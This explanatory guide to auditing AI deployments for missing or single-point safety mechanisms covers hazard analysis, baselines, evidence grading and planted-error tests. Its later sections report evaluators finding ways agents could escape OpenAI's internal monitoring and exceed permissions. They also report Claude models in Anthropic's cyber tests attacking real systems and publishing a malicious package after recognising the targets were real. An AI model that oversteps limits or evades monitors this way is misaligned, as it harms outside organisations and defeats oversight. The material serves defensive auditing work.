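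Missing feedback often shows up at this point. Every controller relies on an internal model of the thing it controls, and it needs information to keep that model correct. In the handbook's main example, an aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect the skid. The shop's manager has to cut the agent off when it repeats a faulty change, so the manager needs a count of account changes that is only moments old. The hourly report does not provide one.

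The auditor now goes through each command and considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard.

| Command | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent changes an address | The customer has moved and asked for the change | The person asking does not own the account | The agent makes the change before it knows who is asking | Does not apply to a single command |
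| Manager cuts the agent off | The agent is repeating a faulty change | The agent is working normally and customers need it | The manager acts after an hour of faulty changes | The manager restores access before anyone has fixed the fault |

Each entry needs a context, since changing an address is harmless when the account's owner has asked for it. Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete, but that applies only to commands in the drawing. If the auditor leaves out the staff tool that edits accounts in bulk, none of its commands will get a row.

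An auditor should keep an entry on the list even if the system already has a safeguard against it. Leveson and Thomas list the failure of an aircraft's automatic brakes, even though the aircraft in their handbook has an alternate braking system, because that system might not work either. Wrong refunds should stay on the list for the same reason, since no one has yet tested whether the shop's identity check works.

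The last step is to explain how each of these commands could go wrong. Four things could defeat the manager's attempt to cut the agent off:

- The manager sees the problem but has to wait for a director's approval.
- The report arrives too late.
- The manager revokes the password, but the agent is still logged in from an earlier session.
- The agent loses its access, but changes already in a queue go through.

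Each of these leads to a requirement. The manager must be able to act without approval, the count of changes must be current, revoking the password must end open sessions, and a halt must also clear the queue.

The analysis can also show how fast a mechanism must be. Suppose the shop decides that a single fault may alter at most 100 addresses. The faulty loop in the second audit altered 50 a minute, so the mechanism would have to detect and stop it within two minutes. An hourly report would be too slow, and a manager might be at lunch, so the stop has to be automatic.

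The list STPA produces can grow long, because the method works from the worst case and does not rank its results by likelihood. STPA is also less developed for some kinds of AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which uses STPA to trace how people could lose control of AI, covers one simple arrangement of controller and process and leaves systems with several AI agents for later work.

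### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts instead from the components. The analyst lists them, works out how each could fail and traces the effects. The shop's entries might include a filter that misses a disclosure, an identity check that accepts a stranger and a report that never goes out. This is a good way to find single-point failures.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a poor way to find a missing mechanism because its worksheet lists the ways existing parts can fail. If a shop has no automatic stop, for example, the worksheet has no row for one. FMEA worksheets often have a column for existing controls, and an empty cell there can reveal a missing detector, but only for a failure the analyst has already listed.

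Some accidents involve no failure. Suppose a courier sends the shop corrected addresses in bulk, and the agent has instructions to apply them. One day the courier sends a test file by mistake. The agent applies it correctly, the database stores the result correctly, and thousands of parcels go to invented addresses.

Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its legs produced false signals as the legs unfolded. This was expected, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software interpreted the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and the software both worked as designed, and the missing mechanism was a requirement to ignore signals from the unfolding legs.

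Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, assign FMEA to scenarios that are "unreliable but not unsafe" and STPA to those that are "unsafe but not unreliable". This division is too simple, since an identity check that accepts strangers is both unreliable and unsafe, and an FMEA would find that failure.

Leveson and Thomas go further and claim that in every comparison, STPA found everything the older methods found, plus many more scenarios, at a lower cost. They wrote the method's handbook and cite presentations at workshops on it as support, so the claim deserves some caution. But the reason to use STPA to look for missing mechanisms doesn't depend on that claim, because a method that starts from existing parts will have trouble listing a mechanism that nobody has built.

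### Three methods applied to a generic AI developer

Carlucci and colleagues, who include researchers at the University of Oxford and the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, tried STPA and two related methods on a composite frontier developer whose staff use an AI agent to write code. They based the composite on the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company reports, and the law. They set aside FMEA because it catalogues failures of single components, and fault trees partly because a gradual loss of control may have no clear triggering event.

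Their first method, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), examines a written description of how an organisation intends to run a system. The analyst looks for someone responsible for each control action and for the feedback that person would need. The analysis produced about 50 items across 21 control relationships. The published material was fairly detailed on monitoring and enforcement but had little on who makes decisions.

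| What the public documents describe | What they leave out |
| --- | --- |
| Pausing or restricting a model, or rerouting its work, when confidence in it drops | Who does it |
| Maintaining the policy on what the model may access | Who does it |
| Assessing catastrophic risk and writing quarterly summaries | Who does it |
| Reporting incidents to the regulator | Who does it |
| Access controls, command lists, automated code tests and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach) | Who writes the rules that these enforce |
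| A safety officer who can approve temporary use before a full audit | A named role that can withdraw the approval |

The last gap is a little narrower than Carlucci and colleagues suggest, because their table of control relationships also lists the safety officer as able to restrict the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. But the documents don't name anyone to take a model out of use if something goes wrong after approval. This matters because a temporary approval can become permanent if nobody is assigned to end it.

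Their STPA examined three controllers: the oversight team, the software engineer and the agent. In one case they highlight, the oversight team shuts the agent down only after it has produced harmful output, because the approval procedure is slow or the warning arrives late. In the published descriptions, a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends, by which time the agent's code could already be in use.

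The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) covers a different danger, that ordinary variations can add up even when nothing fails. Carlucci and colleagues describe how staff might grant one exception after another, delete alert rules that never caught anything and leave the review rules unchanged as the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressure and weaken several safeguards at once. A new model can also arrive overnight while the monitors are still tuned to the old one. Over months, the agent's own code can become the standard for testing its later work. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with the code also tends to confirm the explanation.

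An auditor can use these patterns to add entries to the list, because some mechanisms exist only to keep others working. For example, the shop needs someone to be responsible for the prompt rule and needs to repeat its tests whenever the supplier updates the model.

A study of public documents cannot establish that any of these gaps exists inside a company. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the missing owners may exist without the public knowing. FRAM in particular requires observing how people actually work, whereas safety frameworks describe how they should work. Without operational data, Carlucci and colleagues could not confirm that the hazards they identified occur, and they declined to rank them. They also used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios and help sort them into types, which may have skewed the selection. The results are best used as a list of things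 to check during an audit with inside access.

### Published baselines

A baseline is a ready-made list of controls that its authors expect any system of a certain kind to have. It saves the auditor time and makes audits easier to compare. It also includes mechanisms that the organization's own staff would not have thought of.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, maintains the AI Controls Matrix. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) give audit steps for companies that build applications on AI models, as the shop does. Control AIS-10, on output validation, requires a company to check what its system produces and to filter, change or block it where necessary. In shortened form, the auditor should:

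1. verify that the company has processes and technical controls for validating outputs, and has documented them clearly;
2. verify that these controls detect unsafe outputs and protect against harmful autonomous actions and manipulated content;
3. confirm that testers regularly simulate attacks aimed at producing unsafe outputs;
4. review what the testers found and make sure that it led to improvements;
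5. monitor how effective the control is, using metrics that the company has defined and reviews regularly;
6. make sure that the company updates the control as threats change.

These steps suit the shop's filter against disclosing another customer's data. They would show whether the filter works at all and whether anyone maintains it. But they set no pass mark, so a filter that catches 60 disclosures out of 100 could pass all six steps if the shop tests it, records the result and keeps improving it. The steps also don't cover what happens when the filter misses a disclosure, or whether it runs on the same model as the agent, so an auditor could complete AIS-10 without learning whether the filter is a backup for the prompt rule.

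The auditor also has to choose the right version of the guidelines. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) list seven steps for the same control, AIS-10, but these concern safeguards in the model itself, so a shop that relies on its supplier's result has no evidence about its own filter.

Another baseline would put a way to stop the system on the shop's list. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), by Barrett, Newman and colleagues, adapts the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They wrote it mainly for developers of large models but expect companies that build on those models to benefit too. One of its minimum expectations, Manage 2.4, is that an organisation can override, disengage or deactivate a system that departs from its intended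 use, and that people understand who is responsible for doing so. The wording sets no time limit, so a manager who can revoke a password arguably satisfies it. Only the hazard analysis shows that the shop has two minutes to stop the system.

Baselines have to fit many systems, so they tend to leave out whatever is specific to one system. For example, an auditor probably wouldn't find the courier's test file in any baseline.

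### Two rules in the EU's AI Act

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act bear directly on backups. Both apply to high-risk systems, a legal category for uses that can seriously affect people's safety or rights.

Article 14(5) concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift the requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers two checks disproportionate. Where the rule applies, the auditor can list this exact requirement. Two people can still make the same mistake, especially if the second knows what the first decided.

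Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", including backup or fail-safe plans. Because redundancy is optional, a missing backup is not in itself a breach. To report a breach, an auditor would have to show that the system is less resilient than it could reasonably be.

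Neither provision applies yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through its Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, including biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Article 14(5) concerns biometric identification, so it starts on the first date. Article 15(4) starts on whichever date applies to the system.

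A shop's support agent is not among the listed uses, so neither article applies to it. An auditor who used only the high-risk rules would list no mechanisms for the shop's system and could report that nothing was missing.

### The developer's own claims

Companies make claims about safety in many places, from technical reports to privacy notices. The most organised form is a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks this main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence.

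Suppose the shop has written a short safety case claiming that refunds go only to the account's owner. Three smaller claims support this: the refund code checks that the person asking owns the account, the agent has no other way to pay money out, and staff test the identity check before every software update. The evidence is the code, a list of payment routes and the test records. An auditor can list every mechanism this argument relies on. The test before each update is easy to overlook in a hazard analysis, but it would have caught the fault that broke the identity check in March.

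Ordinary promises can be just as useful. If the shop's privacy notice promises customers an email whenever their address changes, the auditor lists that email as a mechanism for detecting wrong changes. The auditor must then find out whether the shop also sends it when the agent makes the change.

A safety case covers only the system it was written for. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) illustrates this with an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people. RobotCorp has a safety case that it considers adequate for code written by humans. When its chief executive wants to bring in an AI coding agent, the safety team has to look for new ways things could go wrong, including mistakes by the agent and scheming, in which an AI pursues hidden aims. RobotCorp still accepts only a very low risk of physical harm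 and less than $10 million in damage from faulty code, but it can no longer use the old safety case to show that it meets these limits.

Developers are also unlikely to make claims about hazards they haven't thought of. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) looked at how AI developers described their search for hazards in their safety frameworks. They mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic method. Outside review can help, and the title of *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows that at least one developer has had it. Reviewers should look for hazards that the argument leaves out as well as errors in the argument.

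### The shop's list

Different analysts can reasonably draw different control structures from the same documents, as Carlucci and colleagues point out. The shop can have two people list the hazards separately, then use the overlap to estimate how many hazards both missed. Suppose one finds 10 and the other 8, with 6 on both lists, so that they have 12 between them. The second person found 6 of the first person's 10, or 60 per cent. If that person finds 60 per cent of all hazards, the 8 they found imply a total of about 13, so roughly one is still missing. (Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch.) The real total is probably higher, because two people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

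After combining the three sources, the auditor sets each required function beside whatever the shop has.

| Hazard | Required function | Source of the requirement | Existing mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong refund | Refuse unless the person asking matches the account | Hazard analysis | Prompt rule; identity check |
| Wrong refund | Test the identity check before every update | Safety case | |
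| Wrong address | Refuse unless the person asking matches the account | Hazard analysis | Prompt rule |
| Wrong address | Email the customer about every change | Privacy notice | |
| Wrong address | Restore the old address | Hazard analysis | Backup copy |
| Disclosure | Refuse requests for another customer's data | Hazard analysis | Prompt rule |
| Disclosure | Check replies before they go out | Cloud Security Alliance | Filter on the same model |
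| Disclosure | Keep the agent out of other customers' records | Hazard analysis | |
| Runaway action | Give someone the means and the responsibility to deactivate the agent | Barrett and colleagues | Manager can revoke the password |
| Runaway action | Keep a current count of account changes | Hazard analysis | Hourly report, too slow |
| Runaway action | Halt the agent within two minutes of a fault | Hazard analysis | |
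| Runaway action | End open sessions and clear the queue after a halt | Hazard analysis | |
| Runaway action | Restore the altered accounts | Hazard analysis | Backup copy |

An empty cell means that the auditor has not found a mechanism, though one may exist. A filled cell shows only that someone has pointed to one. The table has no row for reversing a disclosure because that is impossible. The shop therefore has to prevent disclosures, which makes the empty cell for keeping the agent out of other customers' records one of the most urgent in the table.

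## Establishing that a mechanism is missing

The auditor could be wrong about any of the five empty cells and eight filled ones in the shop's list. The system may have a working mechanism where the list shows none, and a listed mechanism may be unconnected or handle only part of the traffic.

If the auditor reports a working mechanism as missing, the shop may pay for a second one, and its staff will trust the rest of the report less. Reporting that a mechanism works when it does nothing is worse, because customers stay exposed and everybody stops looking for the problem.

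### Ranking the evidence

The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest, judged by how directly it shows a mechanism acting on a hazard.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public documents | What the company claims | Whether the mechanism exists, and whether others exist that the company has not mentioned |
| Interviews | What staff believe, and who they think is responsible | Whether they are right |
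| Code and configuration | Whether the mechanism exists in the version examined, and which actions pass through it | Whether that version is the one in use, and what people and outside services do |
| Logs | What the mechanism did in real use, and on how much of the traffic | What it would do in a case that has not come up |
| Behavioural tests | How the whole system responds to the inputs tried | Which mechanism responded, and what other inputs would do |
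| A planted event, traced from trigger to response | Which mechanisms acted, in what order and how fast | Events of another size or kind |

The ranking is only a guide, and the Cloud Security Alliance likewise tells auditors to use professional judgement and adapt its procedures to the case. Code ranks higher when auditors are checking whether a mechanism is missing. If an engineer reads every route by which the agent can change an account and finds nothing that could halt it, that is better evidence than a hundred tests in which nothing went wrong. But code can mislead, since the company that hosts the database might run a mechanism that halts the agent, and the shop's own engineers would not see it.

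Weak pieces of evidence can agree and still be wrong, as one row of the shop's list shows. The privacy notice promises customers an email whenever their address changes. The support manager confirms this because she got the email last year after changing her own address on the website. An auditor relying only on documents and interviews would fill the cell.

In the code, however, the agent writes new addresses straight to the database and never calls the function that the website's account page uses to send the email. Last month the shop recorded 900 address changes, 640 made by customers on the website and 260 by the agent. The mail server sent 640 notices, which matches the number of website changes. Finally, the auditor asks the agent to change the address on a test account, and no email arrives within a day. By itself this test would be weak, because the message might have landed in a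 spam folder, but the mail server's log shows that no message was sent.

Customers get the email for every change made on the website but for none the agent makes. An average would hide this. The shop could truthfully report that customers receive notice of 71 per cent of address changes, and a reader could take that to mean that the agent's mistakes have a 71 per cent chance of being noticed.

### Public documents

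Outsiders often have only documents to go on. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, looked for companies' plans for controlling their own internal AI systems. *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) lists "No public control plan found" for several companies. Another company had also published no formal plan, but it told the institute in a survey that it had emergency controls. If it hadn't answered the survey, its entry might have looked like the others, even with the same controls in place. "No public plan found" is accurate for all of these companies, but "no plan" might be wrong for some of them.

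Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices in frontier AI, faced the same limit in August 2026. It assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI on six priority practices from its Control standard. The practices include logging and monitoring what AI systems do inside the company, halting them after a rise in flagged behaviour, and having independent parties check the arrangements.

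Guidelight looked for a containment plan, which Inc. Russia describes as a protocol prepared in advance for when a company detects a model trying to evade human control. The plan should specify which permissions staff will revoke, who may keep working with the model and on what terms, and when staff must shut it down completely. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he was struck by how little the companies had made public about such plans.

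OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, and Anthropic and Meta scored lowest, according to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), an Italian account of TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI earned its score mainly because it had several times suspended work, including internal development and training, after safety incidents and had described what it required before restarting. But Guidelight could not find a formal public plan for future incidents.

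Guidelight used only public material, and the companies objected to conclusions drawn from it:

- OpenAI said that it has a process for restricting permissions, pausing work, limiting deployment or taking a model offline, and that it has used it.
- Google said that the assessment did not reflect all its safety measures, but did not answer when asked whether it had an unpublished containment plan.
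- Meta declined to say whether it had one and pointed to its existing system for assessing risk.

The objection is partly fair. Guidelight measured how much an outsider can verify, and a low score does not establish that a company has no plan. A company may also have an ordinary reason to keep a good plan private. Lily Li, a lawyer who specialises in privacy and AI, told reporters that a company that publishes very specific commitments and then breaks them could face lawsuits for misleading advertising. A company with a good plan might therefore, on its lawyers' advice, say as little publicly as one that has never thought about the matter.

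But the three replies are not equally informative. OpenAI made a claim that an auditor could check, and its past pauses support part of it by showing that managers can halt work. An auditor would need a plan or a drill to learn how fast they would do it next time and who would decide outside working hours. Google and Meta had the chance to say that they had a plan and did not. That is far from proof that they have no plan, so an outsider should still write "not disclosed". An auditor working inside the company under a contract that allows adverse inferences could reasonably conclude more from the same non-answer.

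Legislation may improve this sort of evidence. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will add a similar duty in January. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large developers to build and maintain a technical means of emergency shutdown, according to Inc. Russia. Under such a law, a large developer without a shutdown mechanism would be in breach even if it had never claimed to have one.

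Documents can also describe a different system from the one in use. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded the technical and safety features of 30 prominent AI agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They used public information and also wrote to the developers, who could then mention mechanisms they had never published. The project's website, MIT's *The AI Agent Index* (2025), grades the agents by how much they do without human involvement. Business agents are at levels 1 to 2 as designed but at levels 3 to 5 once customers deploy them. Browser agents operate at levels 4 to 5, with little human intervention.

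For an auditor, the gap between design and deployment is probably the more useful finding. If a supplier's manual describes an agent that proposes actions for a person to approve, but the customer has since let it act alone, the approval step no longer exists. The manual may still accurately describe the product as supplied. The site also reports a transparency gap among 13 highly autonomous agents, where a missing safeguard could do the most harm.

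Even sincere promises can be a poor guide to what a company does. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Its review panel concluded that stated commitments were an unreliable proxy for safety. This judgement about companies' general behaviour justifies asking for better evidence, but an auditor cannot use it to establish whether a particular filter or monitor exists.

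### Asking the staff

Interviews are a good way to correct the error of calling a mechanism missing when it is only undisclosed. The shop's safety case relies on testing the identity check before every update. The auditor asks for the test records and finds that the last entry is from January. The shop has updated the software twice since then, so the cell is empty.

The engineer responsible explains that she still runs the test but stopped filing the results when the folder moved. The auditor can check this against her computer's command history, which shows that she ran the test before both updates. The mechanism exists, so the auditor changes the finding from "missing" to "present, unrecorded, and dependent on one person", which is a much easier problem to fix.

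An auditor learns more by asking someone to show how they would stop the agent now than by asking whether they have a way to stop it. Anyone who has heard of the password can say yes to the second question, but showing the steps reveals whether the person has the right login and knows where the control is. It also helps to ask two people separately who would give the order. If each names the other, nobody is responsible in practice, even if the procedure names someone.

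Staff are less reliable on whether a mechanism works because, as the support manager's email illustrates, people generalise from the part of the system they use. They may also be describing a mechanism they remember approving, without knowing that an engineer switched it off to meet a deadline. An auditor should use interviews to decide where to look, and should write "according to staff" beside any cell based only on interviews.

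### Reading the logs

Logs can establish what happened, but an empty log is hard to interpret. If a filter's log contains no blocked replies for a month, the agent may have disclosed nothing, the filter may have missed every disclosure, or the filter may never have been connected. The auditor can check whether it was connected by looking for a record of the replies it let through. If the agent sent 10,000 replies and the filter examined all of them, the filter was connected, though it may still have missed disclosures. If it examined only 7,000, the other 3,000 went to customers without passing through it.

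This comparison of two totals is simple and catches a lot. One total should come from the mechanism and the other from a separate source, such as the mail server or the database, because a disconnected filter has no count of the items that bypass it. The same comparison, 640 notices against 900 changes, exposed the missing emails.

The auditor should then find out what the uncovered cases have in common. A filter might skip 3 replies in 10. If it skips them at random, because it times out when the servers are busy, every customer has some protection. If it skips them because they go out by email, customers who write by email have no protection, and the filter is missing for them. An attacker can exploit the second gap far more easily, by sending an email.

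### Behavioural tests

An outsider can also test a deployed system by using it. Suppose a company says that its chatbot gives the number of a crisis line to anyone who mentions suicide. A tester could write 50 messages that mention it directly, 50 that only hint at it, and 50 long conversations in which the subject comes up after an hour of other talk. The tester should report the results for each group separately. If the chatbot gives the number in 50 of 50 direct cases but only 20 of 50 indirect ones, the safeguard is largely missing for users who only hint at suicide, and the average for those two groups, 70 per cent, would hide this.

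If a crisis referral appears in all fifty tests, the tester can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 6 per cent, and only for messages like those tested. Testers often use the API so that a program can send the messages, but a company may have put the referral in its app. The tester will then report that the referral is missing, even though every user of the app has it. A tester who uses an adult's account can make the opposite mistake and report that a safeguard is present when it is missing only for children.

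Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to generalize results much beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that each step from a model to a whole system to several interacting agents adds sources of variance to the result. This is a problem for auditors of deployed systems, who have good reasons to test the whole system rather than the model alone.

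Tests that don't resemble real use are less of a problem when the aim is to find a missing mechanism. Reuel and Mallen mainly discuss predicting how a system will behave, which requires realistic tests. A single failure under fair conditions can prove that a safeguard has a gap, however unusual the input, but even a hundred successes can't prove that it has none. The auditor should therefore choose inputs that would expose a gap and shouldn't present the failure rate on them as the rate in ordinary use.

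### Inside access: the pilot at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation had excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards from its scope. A separate exercise at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August 2026, examined one of them, the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to stress-test it. They wanted to estimate how much of the agents' activity the system monitored and to find out whether agents could in principle disable or get around it.

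The two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some of the technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises. Their access was much deeper than Guidelight's but lasted only three weeks, while the second of the four assurance levels assumes months.

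CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from internal agents running on models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring. Public documents might have included the accurate statement that OpenAI monitors its internal agents, but no outsider could have derived this figure from them.

"Eligible" traffic is traffic that the monitoring system could have covered. A monitor can also examine a harmful action without recognising that anything is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor recognises 90 per cent of the harmful actions it examines, and that harmful actions are spread evenly across all the traffic. It would then catch about 68 per cent of them at 75 per cent coverage, and about 85 per cent at 94 per cent coverage. Even if it recognised every harmful action it examined,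 it would catch only 75 or 94 per cent of them.

Between 6 and 25 per cent of the traffic was outside OpenAI's monitoring system. If those sessions are scattered across every team, the monitor is weaker than OpenAI might suppose. If they come largely from one team's experiments, that team's agents have no monitor at all, and the auditor should list it as missing for them. Readers cannot tell from the published percentage which is closer to the truth. Harmful actions may also be spread unevenly, because an agent that wanted to avoid monitoring would have a reason to move its work into the unmonitored traffic.

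METR and Redwood also found several vulnerabilities that agents could have used to escape monitoring or exceed their permissions. OpenAI says it has since patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes. Until someone retests them, the patches belong on the list as developer claims, like the shop's privacy notice.

The findings also describe the monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while the evaluators worked. Coverage could have been considerably higher by the time the evaluators announced the results on 22 October. OpenAI says the findings helped it strengthen the safeguards during that expansion.

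The public can learn only a limited amount from the pilot. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let the company redact sensitive information. They could not independently disclose those redactions, although they could in some earlier work, and they expect more transparency in future. Readers therefore know that the evidence was high-grade but have to rely on a summary of it. This is a real weakness, but without this arrangement there would probably have been no number at all.

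METR tentatively plans to repeat its wider assessment of several companies late in 2026. If the next round included a coverage estimate from each company, all using the same definition of "eligible", readers could start to compare the estimates.

### Tracing a planted error through the shop

The shop's auditor next examines the harm that worries them most, a faulty action that repeats across thousands of accounts. The safeguards on the list are an hourly report and a manager who can revoke the agent's password. Neither has ever had to deal with a real case, so the logs can't show whether they work. The auditor therefore plants a test case to see whether they catch and stop it.

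The auditor runs the test in a copy of the system filled with invented customers, with outgoing mail and parcel orders switched off. The auditor prepares a file of 4,000 address corrections in the courier's usual format. Every false address has the same made-up street name, so the auditor can search for that name in the database, the reports and the backups. The hourly report from the copy goes to the manager's real inbox. The director has approved the test, but the manager doesn't know the day, because a manager expecting an alarm will respond faster than usual.

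The agent works at its normal 50 changes a minute.

| Time | Event | False addresses so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:12 | The file arrives and the agent begins to apply it | 0 |
| 10:14 | The damage reaches the shop's limit for a single fault | 100 |
| 11:00 | The hourly report goes out with address changes marked in red | 2,400 |
| 11:09 | The manager opens the report | 2,850 |
| 11:13 | The manager revokes the agent's password | 3,050 |
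| 11:32 | The agent reaches the end of the file | 4,000 |

The report contained the right number, marked it as abnormal and reached the right person, who acted within 15 minutes. The system would have passed a test that ended when the alert appeared, but the agent stopped only because it ran out of addresses. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers raised a similar concern, that "detection is not prevention", when they questioned developers' reliance on interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) and on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

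The trace also shows that the agent changed another 950 addresses after 11:13 without a valid password, so slowness was not the only problem. To find out why, the auditor repeats the test and has the manager revoke the password after one minute. The agent again finishes the file, because it had logged in at eight that morning and the database checks a password only at login. The cell listing the manager as able to deactivate the agent was therefore wrong, and a faster report would not have stopped the agent.

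In a third run, an engineer ends the agent's session by hand. The agent stops, but the queue keeps running, and 200 changes already in it still go through. So the shop has a way to stop the agent that nobody had put on the list. It depends on an engineer who isn't on call at night, and it takes far longer than the two-minute limit unless that engineer happens to be watching.

After three runs with a large, fast error, the auditor tests a slow one, because the report turns red only above 200 address changes an hour. A fault that altered 150 an hour would reach 3,600 accounts in a day without an alert. The auditor runs one such case for three hours to confirm that the report stays green. The auditor also sends an ordinary file of 15 genuine corrections to check that the report doesn't turn red for those, since the manager would soon learn to ignore it if it did.

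The planted event proves that nothing stopped the agent in these runs, but the shop might have an automatic stop that responds to some other trigger. Before reporting that there is none, the auditor reads the code on each of the agent's routes to the database, checks the settings of the hosting service, and asks both the engineer and the host's support desk whether anything could cut the agent off without a person. None of these searches finds an automatic stop, so the auditor writes in the report: "No automatic stop found in version 3.2 of the agent's code or in the host's settings; 4,000 of 4,000 planted errors completed; alert after 48 minutes; revoking the password had no effect on an open session."

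## Finding harms that only one mechanism prevents

An auditor who finds a working mechanism must also ask what would happen if it failed. Anthropic had to answer that question about its own tests in July 2026, when it disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt stated there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company whose test environment Anthropic was using, had left a connection open. The models came across real systems and attacked them with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.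 One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, covering six runs. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, added a fourth incident, from January.

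The isolation of the test environment failed, and it had little backup. Anthropic's public models come with classifiers that block cyberattacks, but the company had left these off to measure what the models could do without them. It generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the tests had ended, so the only safeguard left during the tests was the models' own safety training. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and carried on. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran it from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5 per cent of the time.

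In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since added several others:

- A classifier watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
- High-risk internal cybersecurity tests run in stronger isolation.
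- Outside testers must verify the isolation before every evaluation and run a live monitor that can end the exercise.
- Prompts must state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment.

Anthropic also replayed the first three incidents to its monitors. The new live monitors reliably caught them, and the classifiers on a public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three. An older monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. The model had written in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the actions.

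In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned with a bias towards continuing and had acted recklessly. This affects how many layers of protection an auditor can count, because a model that explains away evidence of danger is a poor backup for the isolation around it.

### Drawing a fault tree

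Before running any tests, an auditor can look for harms that only one mechanism prevents by drawing a fault tree. The auditor puts the harm at the top and writes below it what must happen for the harm to occur. The auditor joins these events with an AND gate if all of them must happen, or an OR gate if any one is enough. Each branch continues down until it reaches something the auditor can examine, usually the failure of one mechanism.

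Take the invented shop, and suppose the harm is that a customer's parcel goes to an address supplied by a stranger. The prompt rule must fail (P), and nobody must restore the old address before the parcel leaves. The second condition holds if nobody learns of the change in time (N) or if the backup copy is unusable (B). If multiplication stands for AND and addition for OR, the tree becomes:

harm = P × (N + B) = P × N + P × B

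The two products are the cut sets, {P, N} and {P, B}. Each has two members, so the shop appears to have a backup for the prompt rule.

But the shop sends no email when the agent changes an address, so N has already happened. An auditor should enter every missing mechanism in the tree as already failed, which shrinks {P, N} to {P}. {P, B} then drops out because P alone is enough to cause the harm, whether or not the backup copy works. The remaining sets are the minimal cut sets, from which the auditor can remove nothing without blocking the harm. The auditor flags every minimal cut set with one member, because it identifies a sole mechanism.

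For the runaway action the minimal cut set is empty, since the planted error altered 4,000 addresses without any further failure.

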